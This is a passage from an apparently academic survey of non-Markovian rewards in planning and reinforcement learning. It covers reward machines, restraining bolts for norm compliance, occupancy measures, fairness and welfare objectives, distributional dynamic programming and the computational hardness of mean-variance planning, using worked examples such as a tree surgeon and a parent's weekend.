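The algorithm finds the labels by working out what must have been true one step earlier for each condition to hold now. Suppose the robot earns a reward if it delivers coffee exactly two steps after a request. Two facts, whether it is delivering coffee and whether someone is making a request, give four situations. A complete record of the last three situations would have 64 values, but the algorithm needs only 12 labelled states. Choosing acts requires only 8 classes: the four situations, each with or without a request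 one step earlier. The other four states only show whether the robot has just earned a reward, which no longer affects its choices.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011; first appeared in 2006) presented software for developing and comparing methods of this kind. The paper's own method builds the enlarged states during the search for a plan, so it never creates states the process cannot reach.

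In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) used a more expressive logic for finite runs, which can also describe procedures. For example, a designer can use it to reward a physician for repeatedly checking a patient and then updating the record, uploading to the server occasionally and always at the end. Their method turns each reward condition into an automaton and combines the automata with the original states. They prove that if each automaton is as small as possible, the combined process is too, provided the conditions have separate rewards. A designer can therefore add a new rule without rebuilding the memory for the old ones.

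For the tree surgeon's two rules, one automaton records whether she has warned and the other records whether she owes an apology. Of the four combinations, "warned and apology owed" never occurs, because a cut uses up the warning and the next act settles or breaches the duty to apologise. Building the states forward from the start, which the method of Brafman and colleagues also allows, therefore produces only the three records in the table.

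### Reward machines

Planning requires known probabilities, but a reinforcement learner has to discover how its environment works. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reward Machines* how a learner can use an automaton that its designer has written. A *reward machine*, which they introduced in 2018, is a finite automaton that also gives rewards. A *labelling function* translates what happens in the environment into the events the machine uses, such as "warned" or "hit someone".

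Their main algorithm extends Q-learning. Write $Q(s,u,a)$ for the estimated value of act $a$ in state $s$ when the machine is in state $u$.

1. Set up a table with an estimate for every combination of $s$, $u$ and $a$.
2. Start a run with the environment and the machine in their initial states.
3. Choose an act, usually the one with the highest estimate but sometimes a random one.
4. Observe the next state $s'$ and use the labelling function to identify the events.
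5. For *every* machine state $\bar{u}$, calculate the reward $\bar{r}$ and next machine state $\bar{u}'$ that these events would have produced.
6. Move each estimate $Q(s,\bar{u},a)$ part of the way toward $\bar{r} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',\bar{u}',a')$, or toward $\bar{r}$ alone if the run would have ended there.
7. Continue from the actual next state, and start a new run when this one ends.

Ordinary Q-learning on the enlarged process updates values only for the machine state that actually occurred. FairQCM applies the same idea of alternative memories to fairness.

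Suppose all the tree surgeon's estimates start at 0 and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. She warns, then cuts without hitting anyone. This one cut raises the estimate for cutting after a warning to 2.5. She also learns from it that two things she hasn't done are bad, as the estimate for cutting with a clear record falls to −0.5 and the estimate for cutting with an apology owed falls to −3.5.

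Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy if the learner keeps trying every act in every state. The proof depends on the environment behaving the same way whatever state the machine is in. If calling out made passers-by step aside, the learner could not judge how dangerous it is to cut without a warning from cuts made after one. The designer would then have to include the warning in the environment's state too.

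In their early experiments, a simulated agent in an office learned four tasks, such as delivering coffee without breaking any decorations. Over 60 runs, the algorithm reached optimal behaviour much faster than ordinary Q-learning on the enlarged process. The difference was larger in a Minecraft-like world with ten tasks and rarer rewards. In a third environment, a cheetah-like robot had to run back and forth between two points. With the new method, it learned to complete about 9 laps in 1,000 steps, while the standard method was still no better than random after 30 million training steps.

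They also tested a hierarchical method that learns a separate sub-plan for each move from one machine state to another. It often learned faster at first but settled on a worse plan. In the office, it can lead the agent to the nearest coffee station even if another is on a shorter route to the delivery point. The cheetah ran at full speed to each turning point, overshot it and completed only about 6 laps. Each sub-plan was good at reaching the next machine state but did not account for what came afterwards, so together they did not form an optimal plan. The hierarchical method did best when the task was only to reach a distant point as soon as possible.

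Recent work has made reward machines easier to specify and to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) removes the need for a separate labelling function. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) replaces yes-or-no conditions with degrees of fulfilment, which give the learner more frequent rewards. In its experiments, degrees of fulfilment worked at least as well as yes-or-no conditions, and better in some environments.

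### Restraining bolts

The person who sets an agent's task may not be the one who sets its ethical limits. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, consider an authority that adds a rule to an agent whose sensors differ from its own. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. The rule is to give each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors, but the robot cannot recognise people or remember whom it has served.

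The bolt has its own sensors and an automaton for the rule. It gives the robot extra rewards and the automaton's current state, but not the facts about the guests. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can learn an optimal policy from that state and its own observations.

The proof assumes that these two things and the robot's act are enough to predict what the bolt will observe next. The assumption holds if the same guests always sit in the same places, because the robot can then learn from experience which seats should not get wine. If minors and adults change seats between parties, the robot cannot tell them apart, and it may not learn the difference from the automaton until after it has broken the rule.

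Rewarding compliance creates another problem. The tree surgeon complies with "warn before each cut" whenever she is not cutting, so rewarding every compliant step would encourage her to stand still and prolong the day. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) therefore penalises violations instead. Its automaton resets after each violation so that it can detect the next one.

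Penalties also suit *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which take effect when someone has violated another duty. One example is the duty to apologise for hitting someone. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of an agent that should keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it fails, should place an order next. A rule that excludes all plans with violations gives no guidance after the first violation.

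The size of each penalty determines which rule prevails when two conflict. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025) calculates penalties that enforce a strict order of priority, and guarantees that optimal policies minimise violations in that order. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, extend the approach to neural networks that play Pac-Man. They point out that if every act carries some risk of violating the most important norm, strict priority can make an agent ignore its task and all other norms to reduce that risk slightly. Absolutist moral theories have the same difficulty with uncertainty. The 2026 paper's solution is to let a large improvement on a lesser norm outweigh a small loss on a more important one.

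### Memory that the agent learns

An agent can also learn what to remember, for example by searching for a small automaton that reproduces all the rewards observed so far. If cutting without a warning scored −1 in one run and cutting after a warning scored 5 in another, the automaton must distinguish the two cases.

This becomes unreliable when rewards vary for other reasons. If one warned cut scores 4.9 and another 5.2, the search may add machine states to explain what is only noise. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes several earlier methods as fragile for this reason and uses machines whose rewards can be random. A more basic problem is that an inferred automaton includes only distinctions that made a difference in the examples. If the tree surgeon never hit anyone during training, nothing in her experience would show that a hit calls for an apology.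 This matters especially for ethical rules, because serious harms should be rare in training.

Another approach is to train a recurrent neural network, which needs no explicit automaton. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) compares such a network with hand-written memory. The agent had to touch eight numbered balls, then reproduce the sequence of odd and even numbers in reverse by touching one of two other balls for each number. On the smaller map, the recurrent network improved but remained erratic. On the larger one, it never learned the task, while the agent with hand-written memory succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode.

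The comparison favoured the hand-written memory, because its designers had specified exactly what to store, while the network had to learn this from the rewards. Rewards can be a poor guide to what to store. The tree surgeon gets no reward when she gives her warning, and the warning affects her reward only once she cuts. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes tasks in which the reward directly reinforces the steps that advance the memory from tasks in which it does not. Giving the agent the correct machine state makes the rewards Markovian in both kinds of task.

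Hand-written memory is therefore more reliable when the rule is known and the events are easy to detect. A designer can also check every transition in advance, as in the tree surgeon's table. A learned memory may pick up a distinction that the designer missed, but only if the distinction affected the rewards during training.

### How fast the memory grows

The number of classes depends heavily on the value. The table gives four examples, counting all the histories that a planner has to distinguish.

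| Value | What the planner has to record | Classes after 10 steps | Classes after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn before cutting and apologise after a hit | Which of the three records applies | 3 | 3 |
| Answer requests exactly ten steps later | Which of the last ten steps brought a request | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Give two people equally many goods, one per step | The difference between their totals | 11 | 21 |
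| Return by exactly the route taken, with four possible moves per step | Every move so far | 1,048,576 | About 1.1 trillion |

Tracking several values multiplies these numbers. A planner who followed the first three rules for 20 steps might need 3 × 1,024 × 21 = 64,512 records for each state of the environment. Short rules can also require large automata. In the worst case, a formula in the logic of Brafman and colleagues translates into an automaton whose size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, though they say that most automata are manageable.

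The last two rules in the table have no fixed limit, so a reward machine, which has a finite number of states, cannot express them if runs can be arbitrarily long. In such runs, it cannot even count how often the agent has visited a place. In 2024, Bester and colleagues introduced *counting reward automata*, which add counters that can grow without limit. With two or more counters, these automata can represent anything a computer program can compute, but the agent may have to learn what to do for every combination of counts.

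Varricchione and colleagues add a *stack* instead, a pile of entries that the machine can read only from the top. A stack suits tasks in which an agent has to retrace its steps, such as a rescue where it must return by a route already found to be safe. The machine puts each outbound move on the stack. To return, the agent reverses the top move, removes it and continues with the next.

No two of these routes are equivalent, because retracing one would be wrong after taking the other, so the stack must hold the whole route. But the agent needs only the top entry to choose its next move, so it has a few cases to learn instead of a million. Varricchione and colleagues prove that an agent can safely ignore the lower entries if all stacks with the same top entries have the same value and the same best acts.

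These methods were tested in mazes of three sizes. An agent that saw only the top of the stack learned to fetch a treasure and retrace its route in all three. An agent that saw the whole stack and one that encoded the route in counters each succeeded only in the smallest maze. When the counter agent also made updates for alternative memories, it never learned the task, because there were exponentially many memories to update. On a different task that required only equal counts, counters with these extra updates worked about as well as seeing the top of the stack.

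### Facts that never reached the record

State augmentation cannot help with facts that the planner never observed. Suppose the tree surgeon wears ear protection and cannot tell whether she has hit anyone. She can instead store the probability that she owes an apology, which is 20% after each cut. With two steps left, apologising is worth 0, while warning and then cutting again is worth 3.8 − 0.2 × 6 = 2.6. She therefore never apologises, and her best plan for four steps is worth 7.6, the same as if she had no record.

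Labelling errors have similar effects. If a camera mistakes a falling leaf for a twig that hits someone, the record wrongly shows that she owes an apology. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler acknowledge that a correct labelling function is a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggest that a separate technique such as object detection could supply the labels.

Merging histories can also discard facts that later matter. The tree surgeon's three records do not include whom she has hit. If she later decides that she should avoid working above someone she has already hit, she cannot tell from the record "clear" who that is. She could keep a full log as well as the record she uses for planning. The log would not slow down her planning, and she could use it to work out a new record if her values changed.

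### Whether the whole history makes the principle trivial

A planner can always make Bellman's principle hold by using the whole history as the state, so one might object that the principle is true but useless. Bacchus and colleagues call the result a "trivial MDP" (Markov decision process). Its number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps, even if the reward depends only on whether the agent has ever reached a certain place, which a single yes-or-no entry could record. Because no history occurs twice within a run, the planner can never reuse an earlier solution.

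As the objection holds, we learn very little from the mere fact that an adequate state exists. But we can refute the claim that a particular small record is enough by finding two histories that share the record but require different choices. Three different records are enough for the tree surgeon however long she works, while no short record is enough for an agent that has to retrace its route. The principle is useful for the tree surgeon because many histories share each record.

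Counting classes also limits what a planner can justify adding to the state, because an entry belongs there only if some comparison under the value depends on it. The count does not show that the value is reasonable, since a mother's secret preference for Benjamin would also produce classes.

Storing the whole history also achieves less than the objection implies. For values that depend on what might have happened, such as fair chances or CVaR, the planner must add a quantity that the history does not contain, such as the chance each child had or the target for the total. The planner can choose that quantity correctly only by considering all the branches together.

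## Optimising the whole plan at once

To consider all the branches together, a planner can describe each whole plan by how often it leads to each situation and act. It can then search over these descriptions without first finding the best sub-plans.

### Occupancy measures

The *occupancy measure* of a plan gives the probability $q_h(s,a)$ that someone following the plan will be in state $s$ at step $h$ and take act $a$. The expected return is then

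$$\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,r_h(s,a).$$

The table gives the occupancies of two plans for the parent's weekend, and those of a parent who tosses a fair coin on Friday to choose between them.

| Situation and act | Climbing on both days, but the cinema if tired | Cinema on both days | Coin toss between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday, climbing | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Saturday, cinema | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
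| Sunday rested, climbing | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sunday rested, cinema | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sunday tired, cinema | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

Numbers in such a table describe a possible plan if none is negative, Saturday's add up to 1, and the probability of being in each state on Sunday equals the probability of arriving there:

$$\sum_a q_{h+1}(s',a) = \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,q_h(s,a).$$

For a rested Sunday in the last column, the left side is 0.25 + 0.5. The right side is 0.5 from Saturdays at the cinema plus half of 0.5 from Saturdays spent climbing.

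These conditions are linear, so any weighted average of two occupancy measures also satisfies them. The set of occupancy measures is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. It has flat faces, and its corners correspond to plans without randomising.

A planner can turn an occupancy measure back into a plan by dividing the occupancy of each act by the total for its state:

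$$\pi_h(a\mid s) = \frac{q_h(s,a)}{\sum_b q_h(s,b)}.$$

In the last column, this means going climbing on a rested Sunday with probability 0.25/0.75, or one third. A parent who randomises in this way has the same occupancies as one who tosses the coin on Friday and remembers the result. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, cite Altman (1999) for the general result that any history-dependent plan has the same occupancies as some plan that depends only on the step, the state and a random draw. Memory therefore doesn't help when the objective depends only on occupancies.

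It can still matter for other objectives. The parent who tosses the coin on Friday takes the same child out twice on 75% of weekends, while the one who randomises each day does so on 42%. An occupancy measure shows how often each outing happens, but not which outings happen on the same weekend.

### Linear programming with a limit on an average

*Linear programming* maximises a sum subject to linear constraints. It suits limits on expected totals, because these are also linear in the occupancies. A problem with twenty states, three acts and ten steps has 600 unknown occupancies.

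Suppose the parent wants Ben to have at least 1.25 outings per weekend on average. The best plan without this requirement is the cinema on Saturday and climbing on Sunday, which is worth 15 but gives Ben only one outing. The program adds one constraint to those that define a plan:

$$q(\text{Saturday, cinema}) + q(\text{rested, cinema}) + q(\text{tired, cinema}) \ge 1.25.$$

The solution is to go to the cinema on Saturday, then on Sunday to go climbing with probability 0.75 and back to the cinema with probability 0.25. This plan is worth 7 + 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 7 = 14.75. Without randomising, the only plan that meets the requirement is the cinema on both days, which is worth 14.

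The new constraint removes the corner worth 15 from the set of plans. The best remaining point lies on the edge between that corner and the one worth 14, so the optimum involves randomising. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) cites Altman for the fact that constrained problems can have randomised optima. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) rules out ordinary backward induction for the same reason. A bonus of 1 for each of Ben's outings would make both acts worth 8 on a rested Sunday, but backward induction would then allow any mix of the two, not just the one that chooses the cinema exactly a quarter of the time.

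*Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that a planner with $K$ limits on long-run averages never has to randomise in more than $K$ states, provided every fixed plan eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. Alternatively, the planner can randomise once, at the start, by drawing one of several deterministic plans. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) sharpens the classical bound of $K + 1$ such plans by not counting limits that are inactive or that duplicate each other. The parent, who has one limit, needs two plans. Since the limit is on an average over many weekends, the parent could also avoid randomising by going to the cinema on both days every fourth weekend.

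### Convex objectives

Some objectives depend only on occupancies but are nonlinear in them. Suppose a planner has one good, worth 3 units to Ann and 2 to Ben, and wants to maximise the sum of the square roots of their *expected* benefits. If Ann gets the good with probability $p$, the objective is $\sqrt{3p} + \sqrt{2(1-p)}$, which is highest at $p = 3/5$.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, study problems of this kind, where the planner minimises a convex function of the occupancies or, equivalently, maximises a concave one. They prove that no single fixed reward works for all such problems. Every reward has at least one optimal plan that doesn't randomise, but in some of these problems, including this one, all such plans are suboptimal.

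They show that a *sequence* of ordinary reward problems is enough. In one version, each round has three steps:

1. Average the occupancy measures of all the plans found so far.
2. Set the reward for each act to the rate at which the objective would improve if that act became slightly more frequent.
3. Find the best plan for these rewards by any standard method, and include it in the average.

The next table starts after two rounds, one of which produced the plan "always Ann" and the other "always Ben".

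| Round | Ann's average benefit so far | Ben's average benefit so far | Reward for choosing Ann | Reward for choosing Ben | New plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.22 | 1 | Always Ann |
| 4 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.06 | 1.22 | Always Ben |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.22 | 1 | Always Ann |
| 6 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.12 | 1.12 | Either |

After five rounds, Ann has received the good in three of the five plans, and 3/5 is the optimal probability. The rewards in round 6 are then equal, so a planner could not identify 3/5 from them. The answer is the average of the plans rather than the last plan.

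With suitable algorithms, the error after $K$ rounds is at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The same approach covers limits on averages. In the weekend example, the bonus for Ben's outings would rise whenever his average was below 1.25 and fall whenever it was above.

### Expected totals and actual totals

The plan that gives Ann a 3/5 chance looks fair in expectation, but one person always ends up with nothing. Let $G$ be the list of everyone's totals at the end of a run, and $W$ a welfare function. A planner can maximise either the welfare of expected totals, $W(\mathbb{E}[G])$, or the expected welfare of totals, $\mathbb{E}[W(G)]$. The table compares these two objectives when the planner can also give Ann and Ben each a voucher worth 0.9 units.

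| Plan | Welfare of expected totals | Expected welfare of totals |
|---|---|---|
| Ann with probability 3/5, otherwise Ben | 2.24 | 1.60 |
| Always Ann | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| A voucher each | 1.90 | 1.90 |

The lottery is best by the *ex ante* standard and worst by the *ex post* standard, two standards from the debate about fair chances. For any concave welfare function, expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of the expectations.

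*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) drew the same distinction for objectives in general. Averaging first makes sense when the total over many runs matters, and scoring each run first makes sense when each run matters by itself. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, study the cases between these extremes. Suppose a fair coin decides who gets a good worth 1 in each run, and the score is the sum of the square roots of the two people's average benefits over all the runs. The expected score is 1 after one run, 1.21 after two and 1.39 after ten, and it approaches 1.41 as the number of runs grows.

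Mutti and colleagues prove that, if the objective does not change too abruptly, the loss from optimising a plan for infinitely many runs but using it only $n$ times shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. They warn that the loss can be large for a robot trained in simulation and then used once. The loss is zero for ordinary rewards and for linear limits on averages.

Work on fairness has used both objectives. In *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020) maximise the welfare of expected totals. Their welfare function sorts people from worst-off to best-off and gives the worst-off the most weight. They prove that some optimal plan depends only on the current state and possibly a random draw, so the planner needs no record of who received what.

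This plan may no longer look best later. Suppose the weights are 5/9 for the worse-off person and 4/9 for the other. Ann receives 2 units, and the planner then chooses between giving Ben 2 and giving each person 1. Judged from the start, with Ann's first 2 units included, giving Ben 2 scores 2 and giving each person 1 scores 1.89. Judged from the second step, without those units, giving Ben 2 scores 0.89 and giving each person 1 scores 1. Siddique and colleagues show that this conflict disappears for long-run averages if the planner can always return to the same situations, because no finite stretch of the past affects the average.

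In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Fan, Peng and colleagues maximise expected welfare instead, to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every run. The agent then needs memory. In one of their examples, 1 unit goes to one of $n$ people at random, then the agent gives 1 unit to everyone except one person it chooses. If it remembers the first recipient, it can leave that person out, so everyone ends up with 1 and Nash welfare (the geometric mean) is 1. Without memory, it leaves out the right person with probability $1/n$. Otherwise someone has nothing and Nash welfare is 0, so expected Nash welfare is $1/n$.

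The Welfare Q-Learning algorithm estimates each person's total future benefit and chooses the act that gives the highest welfare when these totals are added to what people already have. It achieved higher Nash welfare than three simpler methods in simulations of a taxi service and of resource gathering. Its estimates converge, but not necessarily to an optimal plan, because they are calculated as if later choices did not depend on earlier benefits.

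The case of Ann's 2 units shows how this can go wrong. Considering only the second step, the algorithm predicts that each person will get 1 unit, since giving Ben everything would have a Nash welfare of zero. It therefore predicts final totals of 3 and 1, with a geometric mean of 1.73, and would choose to secure 1.9 units for each person at the start if it could. But if it had given Ann the 2 units, it would have taken into account at the next step that Ben had nothing and given him 2, for a Nash welfare of 2.

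Some problems need more than one of these objectives. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) consider three employees who share tasks involving toxic substances. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 units in a day or 400 in a month. The most skilled employee absorbs an average of 17.5 units a day from the most toxic task, which is safe on any one day but adds up to 525 over thirty days. If the next most skilled employee takes a turn, the average dose that day is 28, above the 25-unit level. The employer also has to consider average exposure over many months. Mertens and colleagues argue that current methods handle each timescale separately, but not all of them together.

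### Learning from scores for whole runs

*Policy-gradient* methods adjust a plan gradually in whatever direction improves its average score. Let $\theta$ stand for the adjustable numbers in a plan, such as the weights of a neural network, and let $U(\tau)$ be the score of a whole run $\tau$. The direction of improvement is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[U(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}\left[U(\tau)\sum_h \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\right].$$

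The learner tries out the plan, scores each run, and makes the acts in high-scoring runs more likely. The environment's probabilities do not appear in the formula because they do not depend on $\theta$. The score can depend on whether the children took turns or anyone broke a promise, because it does not have to be a sum of rewards. To maximise the welfare of expected totals, the learner can estimate the direction that raises each person's expected total, then weight these directions by how much each person's gain would raise welfare.

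The method guarantees less than backward induction, because it may stop at a plan that no small change improves. Suppose a learner gives away one good on each of two days. The run scores 10 if Ann gets the first good and Ben the second, 8 for the reverse, and 0 if the same person gets both. The learner keeps no record of who got the first good. It currently gives Ann the first good with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8.

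Giving Ann the first good more often would lower the average score, because she would usually get the second as well. The learner therefore moves toward Ben first and Ann second, which scores 8. Changing either day alone in that plan would reduce the score to 0. If the learner could remember the first recipient and kept trying both first choices, it would learn to alternate whichever person it started with, and could then discover that starting with Ann is better. Scoring the whole run makes it possible to reward turn-taking, but memory can still make turn-taking easier to learn.

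A single score also gives little information about which acts were responsible for it. In a run of 100 steps, one bad decision lowers the score that the learner applies to the other 99. The usual remedy is to compare each act with the average for its state, using separate estimates of future reward. This method assumes that the score is a sum of rewards from individual steps, so it needs an enlarged state when the score is not.

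### Planning with the full range of results

Another approach, *distributional dynamic programming*, keeps backward induction but records the probabilities of all possible future returns at each state, instead of only their average. One might expect this to allow us to optimise any feature of the total return.

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that without discounting or additions to the state, the only continuous objectives distributional dynamic programming can always optimise exactly are the average, exponential utilities (which correspond to entropic risk), and objectives that rank plans in the same way as one of these. Ordinary dynamic programming can already handle the average and exponential utilities.

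Their proof shows that the objective must satisfy the independence axiom and that adding the same amount to every result must not reverse a preference. A rescue team that maximises the expected square root of the number of people saved violates the second requirement. If its first trip saved nobody, saving 4 people for certain on the second trip is better than an even chance of saving 0 or 10 (an expected square root of 2 against 1.58). If the first trip saved 10, the gamble is better (3.82 against 3.74). The team therefore can't choose between these options from the possible results of the second trip alone, and must also know the result of the first.

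Full distributions are still useful for evaluating a given plan, although the number of possible returns can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Marthe and colleagues therefore also study approximations that keep a fixed number of representative values. With 1,000 representative values on a 70-step problem whose rewards are 0 or 1, the actual error in the distribution was about half their bound of 2.45 units of return.

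*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* goes further by adding a *stock*, a running record of past rewards. After each reward $r$, the stock changes from $c$ to $(c+r)/\gamma$. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward of 3 adds 6 to the new stock, because it counts as much as a reward of 6 one step later. The planner then evaluates the distribution of the stock plus the future return. The stock can have a separate entry for each person, so the method can also maximise expected welfare.

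With a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the method can optimise the expected value of any function of the total. More generally, the objective must be *indifferent to mixtures*, meaning that if one plan is at least as good as another from every starting point, it must still be at least as good when the starting point is random. A variance penalty violates this condition for the same reason that it violates independence.

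Planning one step at a time can also fail when a problem has no fixed end. Suppose an agent cares only whether its total reward is above zero, and at each step it can either take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait. Waiting once more does no harm if the agent eventually takes the reward, so a planner that looks one step ahead may choose to wait every time and never take it. The method rules out such cases by requiring that small changes in the distribution of returns have only small effects on the objective. Whether this requirement is necessary is an open question.

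### The computational price

Optimising the welfare of expected totals is comparatively easy because chance makes every good divisible. A planner can give Ann a 37% chance of a painting, even though in any actual run she gets all of it or none. Fan and colleagues show that maximising expected Nash welfare is at least as hard as dividing indivisible goods. In their proof, the goods arrive one at a time, and each act gives the current one to somebody. Even with no randomness, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result closer to the optimum than a certain limit unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

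Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove similar results for planners who want a total with a high average and low variance. Such a planner, after doing unexpectedly well, may seek losses to bring the total back toward the average.

To show that the problem is hard, they ask whether any plan has zero variance. Suppose half of all runs end immediately with a total of 0. In the rest, the agent must choose whether to gain or lose each amount in a list. The variance is zero only if these gains and losses also add up to 0. With amounts of 3, 5 and 8, the agent can gain 8 and lose the other two, but with 3, 5 and 9 no combination works. Deciding whether such a combination exists for long lists of large numbers is NP-hard.

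Keeping a record of the total reward so far improves the best plan and can also make it easier to find. If the plan may depend only on the time and the original state, the problem remains NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. If the plan may also depend on the total so far, and rewards are small whole numbers, linear programming can find the lowest variance for a given average in a reasonable time. With rewards between −10 and 10 over twenty steps, only 401 totals are possible. The program uses the averages of the total and of its square because, unlike the variance, both are linear in the occupancies of the state enlarged to include the total.

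Later work developed more specialised algorithms. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) covers problems with no fixed end and no discounting. Its method replaces the unknown average with a fixed number, solves the resulting problem, and searches over that number, much as a planner searches over targets for CVaR. It finds the best plan after finitely many rounds. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) covers the accumulated reward over a fixed number of steps, the case that Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved hard.
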